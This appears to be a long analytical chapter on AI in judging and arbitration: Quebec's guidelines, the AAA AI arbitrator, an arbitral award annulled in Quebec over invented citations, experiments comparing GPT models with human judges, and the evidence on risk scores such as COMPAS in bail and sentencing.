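Some courts have tried to set limits in advance. In March 2026 La Presse reported that a Quebec ruling cited cases that did not exist. This helped create a sense of urgency among the province's judges, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). On 31 August the chief judges of Quebec's courts signed common guidelines, published by the Cour supérieure du Québec as *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. The guidelines are recommendations, though their wording is strict. The table pairs the main uses they advise against with those a judge may consider.

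| Part of the work | Advised against | Possible under strict conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Analysing or characterising the facts | Making a chronology from facts the judge has already identified |
| Evidence | Assessing evidence or credibility | Summarising testimony or a document in purely descriptive terms |
| Research | Legal reasoning, or seeking outside information that could sway the decision and that the parties have not debated | Finding information in a specific document |
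| Writing | Drafting any part of the reasoning or the order | Correcting, rephrasing or translating the judge's own texts, except draft judgments |
| Other work | Determining the outcome | Administrative tasks unconnected with judicial reasoning |

The guidelines distinguish between describing what somebody said and choosing what is relevant or credible. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a two-page summary of two days' testimony must leave most of it out, and whoever decides what to omit is judging what matters. The guidelines therefore require the judge to check every summary against the notes, recording or transcript, but they also note that this can cancel out the time saved.

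The rules on confidentiality narrow the permitted uses further. Judges should not give an AI tool their draft judgments or their notes on a current case, and for now they should not submit recordings either. According to an optional checklist attached to the guidelines, very little material from a judge's deliberations falls outside the protected categories. A judge who followed all this advice could rarely use AI on a pending case.

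The Superior Court of Québec's *AI Pilot Project Report* (April 2026) found that 89% of participants would be comfortable continuing to use AI tools within a well-defined framework, and 63% recommended wider deployment. Writing support accounted for 63% of uses and legal research for 53%, as many sessions evidently served more than one purpose. The guidelines are stricter partly because judges do not yet have an approved and secure tool, and the courts expect to revise them if one becomes available. But the guidelines also state that judging is an exclusively human act, which would rule out delegating it even to a secure and accurate program.

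### Recital 61, the German constitution and Estonia's supposed robot judge

The European Union takes a similar position in its AI Act of 2024. Under recital 61, AI may support judges' decision-making but should not replace it, and the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". However, a recital explains a law's purpose and does not itself impose duties. The binding part of the Act classes AI that helps judges interpret facts and law as high-risk, which means it is allowed with safeguards. An EU country's constitution would therefore provide a firmer basis than the Act for stopping that country from setting up a machine court.

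Article 92 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, entrusts judicial power to "the judges". Its drafters in 1949 can only have meant people, and German lawyers generally read the word that way. On this reading, parliament would have to amend the constitution before it could give a program the power to decide cases, which takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. But Article 92 does not specify how much help a judge may accept, so it leaves open most of the questions that Quebec's guidelines try to answer.

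Estonia's justice ministry stated in 2022 that the country had no project to develop a "robot judge" and no ambition to start one. It was denying a March 2019 report in Wired, since repeated in many articles, that the ministry wanted such a system to decide small claims of up to €7,000. The ministry was looking at automating procedural steps, for example in the procedure for payment orders. Creditors can use this procedure to collect debts that the debtor does not contest, so it usually leaves little for a judge to decide. Although Estonia is often cited as an example, it is therefore not evidence that a European state has been willing to let a machine settle contested cases.

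### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties take their dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court, and courts normally enforce the result, called an award. Because the arbitrator's authority comes largely from the parties' agreement, arbitration is the natural place to test whether people can consent to a machine's decision.

The American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit body that administers such cases, launched what it calls an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. The announcement by AAA-ICDR (2025), as the association and its international division are known, limits the tool to construction disputes between two parties that need only documents and no witnesses. A case proceeds as follows:

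1. Both parties agree to use the tool, either in advance or once they are in dispute.
2. They submit their documents, and the program summarises the case.
3. The parties check the summary and point out anything the program has misunderstood.
4. The program drafts an award. Its developers trained it on the association's past construction awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled.
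5. A human arbitrator reviews the material, revises the draft if necessary and issues the award.

Formally, this is decision support, since a person can change anything before the award takes effect. Letting the parties check the summary improves on ordinary practice, because litigants seldom learn that a judge has misunderstood them until they read the judgment. But the human arbitrator starts from a complete answer, and if she is short of time, automation bias could lead her to sign it with little scrutiny.

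According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's account, the AAA's AI arbitrator had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, reported that month that lawyers were excited about its possibilities but that many were reluctant to go first. The association puts the savings at 20–25% or more in time and 35–45% in cost, compared with ordinary documents-only arbitration. Since the tool had issued no awards by then, these figures look like projections. Agreement may also be hard to get once a dispute has begun, because a party that benefits from delay has no reason to choose a faster procedure.

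### An award annulled in Quebec

Parties who choose a human arbitrator have not agreed to let AI decide their dispute. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), the Cour supérieure du Québec had to decide what follows if the arbitrator relies on AI anyway. A residential care provider claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for places it had kept available. In August 2025 the arbitrator dismissed the claim because the provider had given notice of the dispute almost three years after the authority's refusal, and their agreement allowed only 90 days. He cited one article, three court rulings and one earlier award in support. Nobody could find the article, and the four decisions did not exist.

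In April 2026, Quebec judge Martin Sheehan annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. Quebec courts can annul an award on that ground, but not merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong. The parties had chosen this arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to a decision by him. Every authority behind his reasoning was invented, so Sheehan concluded that he had delegated his authority to AI and failed to review the result. Sheehan also relied on the value of writing reasons, since people who try to justify a first impression often discover that it was wrong. He ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported case in which a court annulled an award over AI-generated reasoning.

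Invented references do not necessarily show that an arbitrator delegated the decision to AI. He could decide the case himself and then ask a program for authorities to support his view. If that happened here, a person made the decision, although he made it badly. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld contractual notice periods of this kind, so real authorities might have led him to the same result.

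Sheehan's point about reasons holds despite this objection. Whether or not he has already made up his mind, an arbitrator who never reads the cases he cites loses the chance to find out that they do not support him. Sheehan thought checking might have led this arbitrator to reconsider. He added that a few wrong references, or the use of AI as a drafting tool, would not necessarily invalidate an award.

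A claim that an arbitrator handed a ruling to AI is much weaker without invented references, as the American case of *LaPaglia v. Valve* shows. LaPaglia had lost an arbitration against Valve, a video game company, and asked a federal court in California to annul the award. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the arbitrator issued the 29-page award just 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays. LaPaglia alleged that the award contained facts not in the record, and that the arbitrator had talked about using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip.

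He also relied on ChatGPT's opinion that AI had probably written the award, which is one reason The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) calls the claim "iffy". A chatbot's guess about who wrote a text is poor evidence, and people also write quickly before holidays. The facts from outside the record were more serious, but a careless human could also have added them. The court never weighed this evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that it dismissed the case in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, because the dispute raised no question of federal law and involved less than the $75,000 needed to bring it to federal court on other grounds.

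### Help and delegation

Arbitrators used human assistants long before AI, and South African law already has a test for how much an assistant may do. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls assisting the arbitrator Peter Reynolds in a 1999 commercial arbitration while training as a lawyer. Reynolds told him his views on the dispute and how to construct the award. Milo wrote a first draft, which Reynolds restructured and changed substantively. When the losing company learned from Reynolds's bill that Milo had written the draft, it accused Reynolds of delegating his decision.

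In *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd and Another v Diversified Health Systems* (2002), South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the accusation. The parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work, which could include writing a first draft under the arbitrator's direction. The court's test, as Milo quotes it, was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". This test does not depend on who typed the words, so it applies as easily to a program as to a trainee. Sheehan's judgment is compatible with it, since he accepted that arbitrators may use researchers, clerks and help with translation as long as they remain responsible for the reasons.

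The order of work helps to show whether the test is met. Reynolds had formed his view before Milo began to write, so he could tell whether the draft departed from it. An arbitrator who uploads the file, asks a program who should win and then polishes the answer has no view of her own to compare it with. The American Arbitration Association's procedure is closer to the second arrangement, because the program drafts the award before the human arbitrator finalises it. She can still exercise her own judgment, but she needs the time and willingness to reach a different result. The association could test this by putting known errors in sample drafts and counting how many its arbitrators catch. A low rate of changes in real cases could mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them properly.

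Consent can make up for some of what is missing. Milo argues that parties who understand what the AI will do may agree to give it a more substantive role. This argument is persuasive for two companies disputing an invoice, who are free to settle it however they like. Their agreement gives the program an authority that no one gave the tool used in Quebec. The argument is less persuasive for a small subcontractor who has to accept a large builder's standard terms, which can include consent to the tool because the association lets parties agree to it before any dispute exists. The law also limits what parties can agree to. France's code of civil procedure, for example, allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator in a domestic case.

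Two people also cannot consent on behalf of a third. Quebec does not allow arbitration of family matters or of disputes about a person's legal status. Opperman described the dispute in *FJL v TGO* as an investigation into what was best for the children rather than an ordinary contest between their parents. The parents could not have avoided that investigation by agreeing to accept a program's answer, because they had no right to waive their children's interests.

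## Experiments that compare AI with human judges

Researchers have begun to measure how well language models judge by giving them cases that real judges decided in earlier experiments. Unlike a collection of published judgments, an experiment lets researchers change one detail of a case and see whether the ruling changes.

### A war crimes appeal

Momčilo Perišić was chief of staff of the Yugoslav army while it supported the Bosnian Serb forces, which attacked Muslim civilians. An international tribunal convicted him in 2011 of aiding those crimes. Its appeal judges overturned the conviction in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. For an experiment in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide the appeal, using agreed facts, briefs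 from both sides, the trial judgment, the tribunal's statute and one earlier appeal decision.

The researchers varied two details. Some judges received a precedent holding that specific direction is necessary, under which they should acquit, and the others received one holding that it is not. The researchers also replaced Perišić with an invented defendant, either a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The precedent was legally relevant, though not binding, but the defendant's attitude after the war was not supposed to matter.

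The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but they upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the sympathetic one's. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) then compared the judges with 91 law students, who followed the precedent and largely ignored the defendant's character.

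In *Judge AI*, first circulated in January 2025, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, running each of the four versions 25 times. The model behaved much like the students. When the precedent favoured conviction, it upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs. It differed most from the judges when that precedent was combined with the sympathetic defendant. In that version, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, and the judges did so only 40% of the time. When the precedent favoured acquittal, GPT-4o upheld the conviction 10 percentage points less often than the judges, a difference that could be due to chance. Posner and Saran also tried, without success, to prompt the model to decide as federal judges do.

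The human results are rough because only 31 judges took part. Oddly, they upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when the precedent pointed towards acquittal. But *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) tested 299 judges from seven countries on an international criminal appeal and also found no effect of precedent, so the lack of an effect among the 31 judges was probably not a fluke. The model's results are limited too, because a hundred runs of one model show how stable its answers are, which is different from polling a hundred judges. The trial judgment, at roughly 164,000 words, was also too long for GPT-4o, so the model worked from a summary it had written.

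### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

War crimes are far from a judge's ordinary work, so Posner and Saran used a more routine dispute in their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026). Klerman and Spamann had already given the dispute to 61 federal judges in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). A woman was badly injured in a car that her friend was driving. A court had valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, while Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

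Some of them had to decide as if they sat in Wyoming, where the rule is to apply the law of the place of the accident. Others had to decide as if they sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard tells judges to use the law of whichever state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers took this to be the state where both friends lived. A standard leaves the judge more discretion than a rule, which settles the answer in advance. The researchers also varied which state was the friends' home and which was the place of the accident, and whether the passenger or the driver was more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

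GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs. The judges did so 52% of the time, about the rate expected from random choice. The table gives the share of judges who followed the law in each version, calculated from the gaps Posner and Saran report between the judges and GPT-5.

| Court | Law the judge should have applied | Passenger more sympathetic | Driver more sympathetic |
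|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska, full damages | 100% | 75% |
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas, capped damages | 33% | 100% |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska, full damages | 54% | 75% |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas, capped damages | 18% | 33% |

Each version went to about eight judges on average, so the percentages for individual versions are unreliable. Across the whole experiment, sympathy for one side had no statistically significant effect.

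Posner and Saran suspect that many judges wanted to avoid the cap because they thought it unjust to a badly injured woman. Judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law required it in 46%. They also departed further from the law under the standard than under the rule, as expected if they were using the extra discretion to avoid the cap.

A desire to compensate the passenger can only be part of the explanation, because in the four versions where the law already gave her full damages, about a quarter of the judges, averaged across versions, still chose the state that capped them. Habit may explain some of those decisions. In a summary for Lutzi's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2023), Klerman and Spamann report that judges who were supposed to apply the South Dakota standard tended to apply the law of the place of the accident instead.

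Google's Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law in every run. The only models that did worse than the judges were older ones that do not reason step by step before answering, and they did only slightly worse. Some models, including GPT-4o, avoided the cap much as the judges did, so language models do not always follow the law strictly.

A study of sentencing also favours AI models, but its measure is weaker. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark, since nobody knows the correct one. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did. But a program that gave the average sentence every time would get a perfect score on this measure. The result is good evidence that models would make sentences more uniform, but much weaker evidence that they would make them more just.

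### Accuracy or missing judgement

If a judge's task is to apply the law as it stands, GPT-5 did it better than the human judges. In the human experiment, two passengers with identical injuries and claims in the same court could have received awards that differed by $500,000, depending on the judge.

The other reading comes from legal realism, the view that judges respond to morality and policy as well as to legal rules, and sometimes should. Formalism is the opposite view, that judges should follow the rules whatever the consequences. Posner and Saran argue in their working paper that the apparent weakness of human judges "is actually a strength", because people can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome (quoted in Norton and Rapoport, *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, 2025). They add that GPT-4o decided like a student, so anyone who thinks professionals judge better than students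 must also think they judge better than GPT-4o. Posner made the same point in April 2026 by asking an audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

The comparison with students is weak evidence that following precedent is a mistake. Most people would not want students as judges because students have never run a trial or advised a client. Experienced judges might do better if they followed precedent more.

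The realist reading also fits the war crimes experiment less well than the other one. In that appeal, the sympathetic judges treated two men differently for the same conduct because one of them was sorry, not to correct a bad law. Remorse can be a good reason for a shorter sentence, but it has little to do with whether a defendant aided the crimes. Posner and Saran do concede that a judge might take it as evidence of his intent.

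Dislike of the damages cap is easier to defend, because it applies to sympathetic and unsympathetic victims alike and 14 state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind as unconstitutional. Posner and Saran are also unsure whether South Dakota's standard required the law of the friends' home state. If it did not, some of the judges' supposed errors were lawful uses of discretion, and GPT-5's perfect score partly reflects agreement with the researchers' reading of the standard.

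Still, a legislature enacted the cap, and a judge who avoids it by choosing the wrong state's law overrides that legislature without admitting it. Judge Norton describes a more open way to deal with bad law. When the law requires a result she dislikes, she will "hold my nose and do it", but she may criticise the law in a footnote, urge the higher court to reconsider it, or warn the lawyers early enough for them to settle. A test that records only which side won cannot detect any of this.

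Posner thinks the models are formalist because they learn from what he calls the official story of law. Published opinions justify decisions by legal rules, whatever moved the judge, so a model trained on them learns how judges say they decide. Instructions also affect the outcome. When researchers told GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide short cases by what was just, the models disregarded the legal rules, while people given the same cases balanced law against justice. The models could be strict or lenient on request, but they could not identify when a rule should give way. Anyone who tried to train an AI judge to do so would have to decide how often rules should give way.

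### What the experiments leave out

Nobody testified in either experiment. The war crimes appeal came with agreed facts, and in the accident case another judge had already made the findings, so the facts were settled before the model read the file. Real trials often depend on which of two witnesses is telling the truth. Norton says she has often expected to rule one way and then ruled the other after hearing the evidence and arguments.

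Both cases also depended on a single question, and the researchers had supplied the material needed to answer it. This makes the rulings easy to score but leaves out new law, where no precedent fits and a judge must decide whether to extend an old principle. The judges worked under time pressure on an imaginary case, so their 52% may understate how well they do in court.

Models may also be less consistent on harder questions. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who asked several models which of two parties should win a series of hypothetical disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to the same question in up to half of the disputes, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Those models, which include GPT-4o, predate GPT-5, and newer ones may be more consistent. But consistency is useful only when the answer is right. If every court used one model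 and it misread a statute, every litigant would suffer the same mistake. When human judges disagree, higher courts can at least see that a legal question needs settling.

Posner told his audience that when the two sides of a case are evenly balanced, he would prefer "a human to flip the coin", because people could then argue about the result. Neither experiment tested this preference, which is about who should answer for a decision.

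### Volokh's persuasion test

The experiments score rulings against a known answer, which hard cases do not have. *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) proposes a test that does not need one, in which people compare opinions written by a program with opinions written by human judges. Volokh argues that if the program regularly won and was adequately protected against hacking, society should in principle accept it as a judge, even though its opinions involved no human judgment.

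The test has the advantage of examining the justification for each decision, which is how Moor thought people should assess competence when the standards are fuzzy. It could therefore cover cases that involve new law or wide discretion, where counting correct answers is impossible.

Afrouzi makes the main objection, that an opinion can be persuasive without containing the reasons for the decision. Posner raises the same objection as a practical problem, because nobody can be sure that the reasons a model gives actually produced its answer.

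The war crimes experiment shows that human judges have the same problem. The defendant's character strongly affected their rulings, but Spamann and Klöhn found that the judges' written reasons never mentioned it and discussed the precedent, policy and other legitimate considerations instead. This weakens the objection as a reason to prefer human judges, but it also exposes a serious flaw in Volokh's test. A panel reading those opinions could not have known that sympathy had influenced the result. A program could likewise favour one side for a bad reason, write an excellent opinion for that side and win the competition.

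Spamann and Klöhn's method is to change a fact that should make no difference, such as the defendant's remorse, and check whether the ruling changes. This catches what the panel would miss. Testers can do it to a program thousands of times before a court uses it, but few sitting judges would agree to be tested this way. Anyone choosing an AI judge would do better to require both tests than to rely on persuasion alone.

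### Whether people find AI judges fair

Earlier research found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, so they could become less willing to obey a court that ruled accurately but seemed unfair. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments on whether people see proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than the same proceedings before a human one.

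Participants saw the human judge as fairer than the AI judge, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decision was easier to understand. Participants who preferred the human judge seemed to doubt the machine's accuracy and thoroughness more than its ability to let people speak or to understand their point of view. Chen and colleagues conclude that, in some circumstances, people see proceedings before an AI judge as no less fair than those before a human judge.

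If the gap comes mostly from doubts about accuracy, it could shrink as people learn how models perform, so it would be a poor reason to ban AI judges permanently.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found the same gap and a much easier way to close it. Its 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Overall, giving a human the final say eliminated the gap, even when that person scrutinised the recommendation only minimally. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants and partly among some others.

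This result is good news for courts that want to use AI as decision support, but it also makes public approval a poor check on them. Most participants did not seem to mind how much reviewing the human reviewer did, so a court could satisfy them with a judge who approves almost anything the program recommends.

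## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

A common compromise is to have a program advise a judge, who makes the decision. American criminal courts have done this for years with risk scores, which estimate from a person's record how likely they are to miss a court date or commit another crime. Judges in many places see these scores when deciding whether to release someone before trial, and in some states also when sentencing.

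### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The official report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates offenders from one to ten on their risk of pretrial misconduct, reoffending and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, and imposed six years in prison and five under supervision.

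Loomis argued that the scores violated his right to due process in three ways, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). He said he could not check the scores' accuracy because the program's maker, Northpointe, treats its formula as a trade secret. The court answered that he could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his record. He also said he had a right to an individual sentence, while the scores describe groups of similar offenders. The court answered that a score can help a judge reach an individual sentence if other factors support it. Finally, he objected that the scores took his sex into account, and the court answered that this makes the predictions more accurate.

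The first answer addresses only half of the complaint. Loomis could correct an incorrect arrest count, but he could not argue that the program gave arrests too much weight. The judges knew little more than he did about how COMPAS works. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers about this and received few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's request to file a brief.

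The court allowed the use of COMPAS on several conditions. Judges may not use a score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether he can live safely under supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report that contains a score must warn them that:

- the formula is secret;
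- scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies suggest that the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- its makers designed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

These conditions are hard to reconcile with the uses the court approved. It said scores may help divert low-risk offenders from prison, which is a decision about who goes to prison. If other reasons must be enough to support the sentence, a score that changes the sentence is also hard to distinguish from one that determines it. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to settle this in a separate opinion by saying that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it.

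Appeal courts cannot observe that difference. The justices upheld Loomis's sentence largely because the trial judge later said he would have imposed the same one without the scores. He may well have been right, but judges' accounts can leave out what influenced them, as the war crimes experiment showed. The conditions ensure that a judge states other reasons, which helps the defendant, but they do not control how much weight the judge gives the score.

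The warning about minority offenders reflects a dispute that more data alone cannot settle. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputes the analysis. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research, explains why both sides can have a point. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot both mean the same probability of reoffending for each group and produce equal rates of false alarms. Somebody has to choose between these kinds of fairness, and when the formula is secret, neither the judge nor the defendant can see how the maker chose.

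### The New York bail study

The best-known argument for following such predictions comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They used the records of more than 750,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to train a program that predicts who will fail to appear in court. They chose that outcome because its likelihood was the only thing judges could legally consider when deciding whether to release someone in the city's non-felony cases. The researchers could therefore compare judges' decisions with the program's more fairly than in sentencing, where judges also aim to punish and deter.

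In the researchers' simulation, following the program would have cut what they called crime, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The program could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study also found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. A program that merely imitated the judges' decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that inconsistency was part of the problem.

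No judge in the study saw a prediction. The simulation replaced judges' decisions with the program's, so it cannot show what happens when a judge receives a prediction and may ignore it. It also had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

### Why outcomes are missing

Unless a judge releases a defendant, the court can't learn whether he would have returned for trial. The baker's bank likewise can't learn whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid their loans.

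Suppose that 100 defendants have identical records, so a program gives them all the same score. A judge releases 80, of whom 8 miss court, and jails the other 20. The program would have released all 100. If the 20 in jail were like the others, 2 of them would have missed court, for a total of 10. But the judge may have jailed those 20 because of something that was not in the file, such as a remark about leaving town. If 12 of them would have missed court, the total would be 20. The records don't show what the jailed defendants would have done, so the total could be anywhere from 8 to 28.

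Random assignment of cases can narrow the range. Suppose a more lenient judge is randomly assigned another 100 such defendants and releases 95, of whom 18 miss court. Only 5 outcomes are unknown, so releasing everybody would lead to between 18 and 23 missed dates. The first judge had evidently noticed real signs of risk in the defendants she jailed, and a program that relied on her 80 outcomes would have underestimated the risk. Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency between judges in this way, but they had to test a range of assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

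### The Dane County trial

The strongest evidence on what happens when judges receive risk scores comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history to score the risks of a new crime and of a missed court date from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation on bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioners who decide on bail in the county received the assessment in a randomly chosen half of hearings.

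*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results. The commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 for new crime, they released 45% without requiring money when they had the assessment and 58% when they did not. Yet 28% of cases with assessments involved a new crime, against 27% of those without. Nor did the two groups differ significantly in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

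Danser and colleagues suggest two likely reasons: the assessment did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, and bail seemed to make little difference. They estimate that the choice between bail conditions would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. This limits what the trial can show about advice, because if bail hardly affects behaviour, even perfect predictions would have prevented little crime. They could still have spared some people from having to pay.

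Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, therefore examined the accuracy of the decisions themselves. They used interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total, and counted a decision as wrong if it required cash from someone who would have behaved without it, or released someone without payment who then misbehaved. The assessment did not significantly reduce these errors. They also examined what would have happened if the county had followed the tool's recommendations alone. Because of missing outcomes, they could calculate only a range, but it was narrow enough to show that this would have required cash unnecessarily more often than the commissioners did, especially from non-white defendants.

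The data also show that agreement with a tool is a poor measure of its influence. The commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they could see it and in 69.9% when they could not. The recommendation's influence was the difference, 5.6 percentage points.

Evidence from other places is more favourable but weaker. Mecklenburg County in North Carolina adopted the same assessment in 2014. According to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, the county released more defendants and saw no rise in missed appointments or new charges, but it changed other policies at the same time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a review of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending after courts and agencies adopted risk tools. However, more than half of those studies had a serious risk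 of bias.

### Too much trust and too little

In bail decisions, judges seem to override good advice from risk scores at least as often as they follow bad advice. Critics of decision support usually worry about the second fault, known as automation bias.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention. To separate each judge's skill at predicting misconduct from her leniency, the researchers estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as she did. On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges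 did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random.

These figures depend on how the researchers filled in the missing outcomes. If they had only assumed the best or the worst about everyone in jail, the share of judges who did worse could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. They narrowed this range by using the near-random assignment of judges to cases, as in the example above. The method is sound if the pattern among lenient judges also holds for the few defendants whom those judges detained.

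This result seems to contradict the one from Dane County, where people did better than the tool. This may be partly because the mid-Atlantic city built its tool from local data and updated it several times. The studies also measured different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as they stood, including how strict they were, while Angelova and colleagues held strictness constant and compared only who was released. Judges could therefore be better than a tool at deciding how many people to detain but worse at deciding which ones.

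The mid-Atlantic judges also had little chance to learn anything the program had missed. They usually decided from a short written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The result is strong evidence against quick overrides based on a short report, but weaker evidence about judges who hear both sides properly.

There is little evidence that judges defer too much to risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign of over-reliance in the studies they reviewed, and in Virginia the influence of sentencing recommendations weakened over time. But they warn that good studies cover only a few tools, mostly in the United States. Most of these tools just add up points for a few facts. Judges may find it harder to disagree with a language model that drafts a fluent, reasoned decision, and we can't tell from the bail studies whether they would.

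Advice can also influence judges without changing what they believe about the defendant. In Kentucky, bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Albright, an economist, found that a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, who can point to the recommendation if the defendant reoffends.

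Elections seem to have a similar effect in the other direction. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual practice. In both places, judges seem to have used the advice partly to protect themselves from blame.

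### Whether oversight protects anyone

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green (2021) argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these rules expect. The rules still reassure the public, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can point out that a person made the final decision.

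In *Loomis*, the court listed serious doubts about COMPAS, including the lack of any validation in Wisconsin, but allowed judges to keep using it, reasoning that they would exercise discretion. This left individual judges to correct for defects that the court had struggled to understand.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on operators whose control panel had given them misleading information.

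If Albright is right, Kentucky's judges shifted blame from themselves to the tool. Judges are immune from suit and can cite official advice. A junior official who has to clear a pile of automated recommendations has neither advantage, so Elish's warning that people can be blamed for a machine's failures probably applies better to her. In both cases, the person with a complaint has trouble finding anyone who will answer for the decision. A human reviewer does not close this responsibility gap if she could not realistically have decided otherwise.

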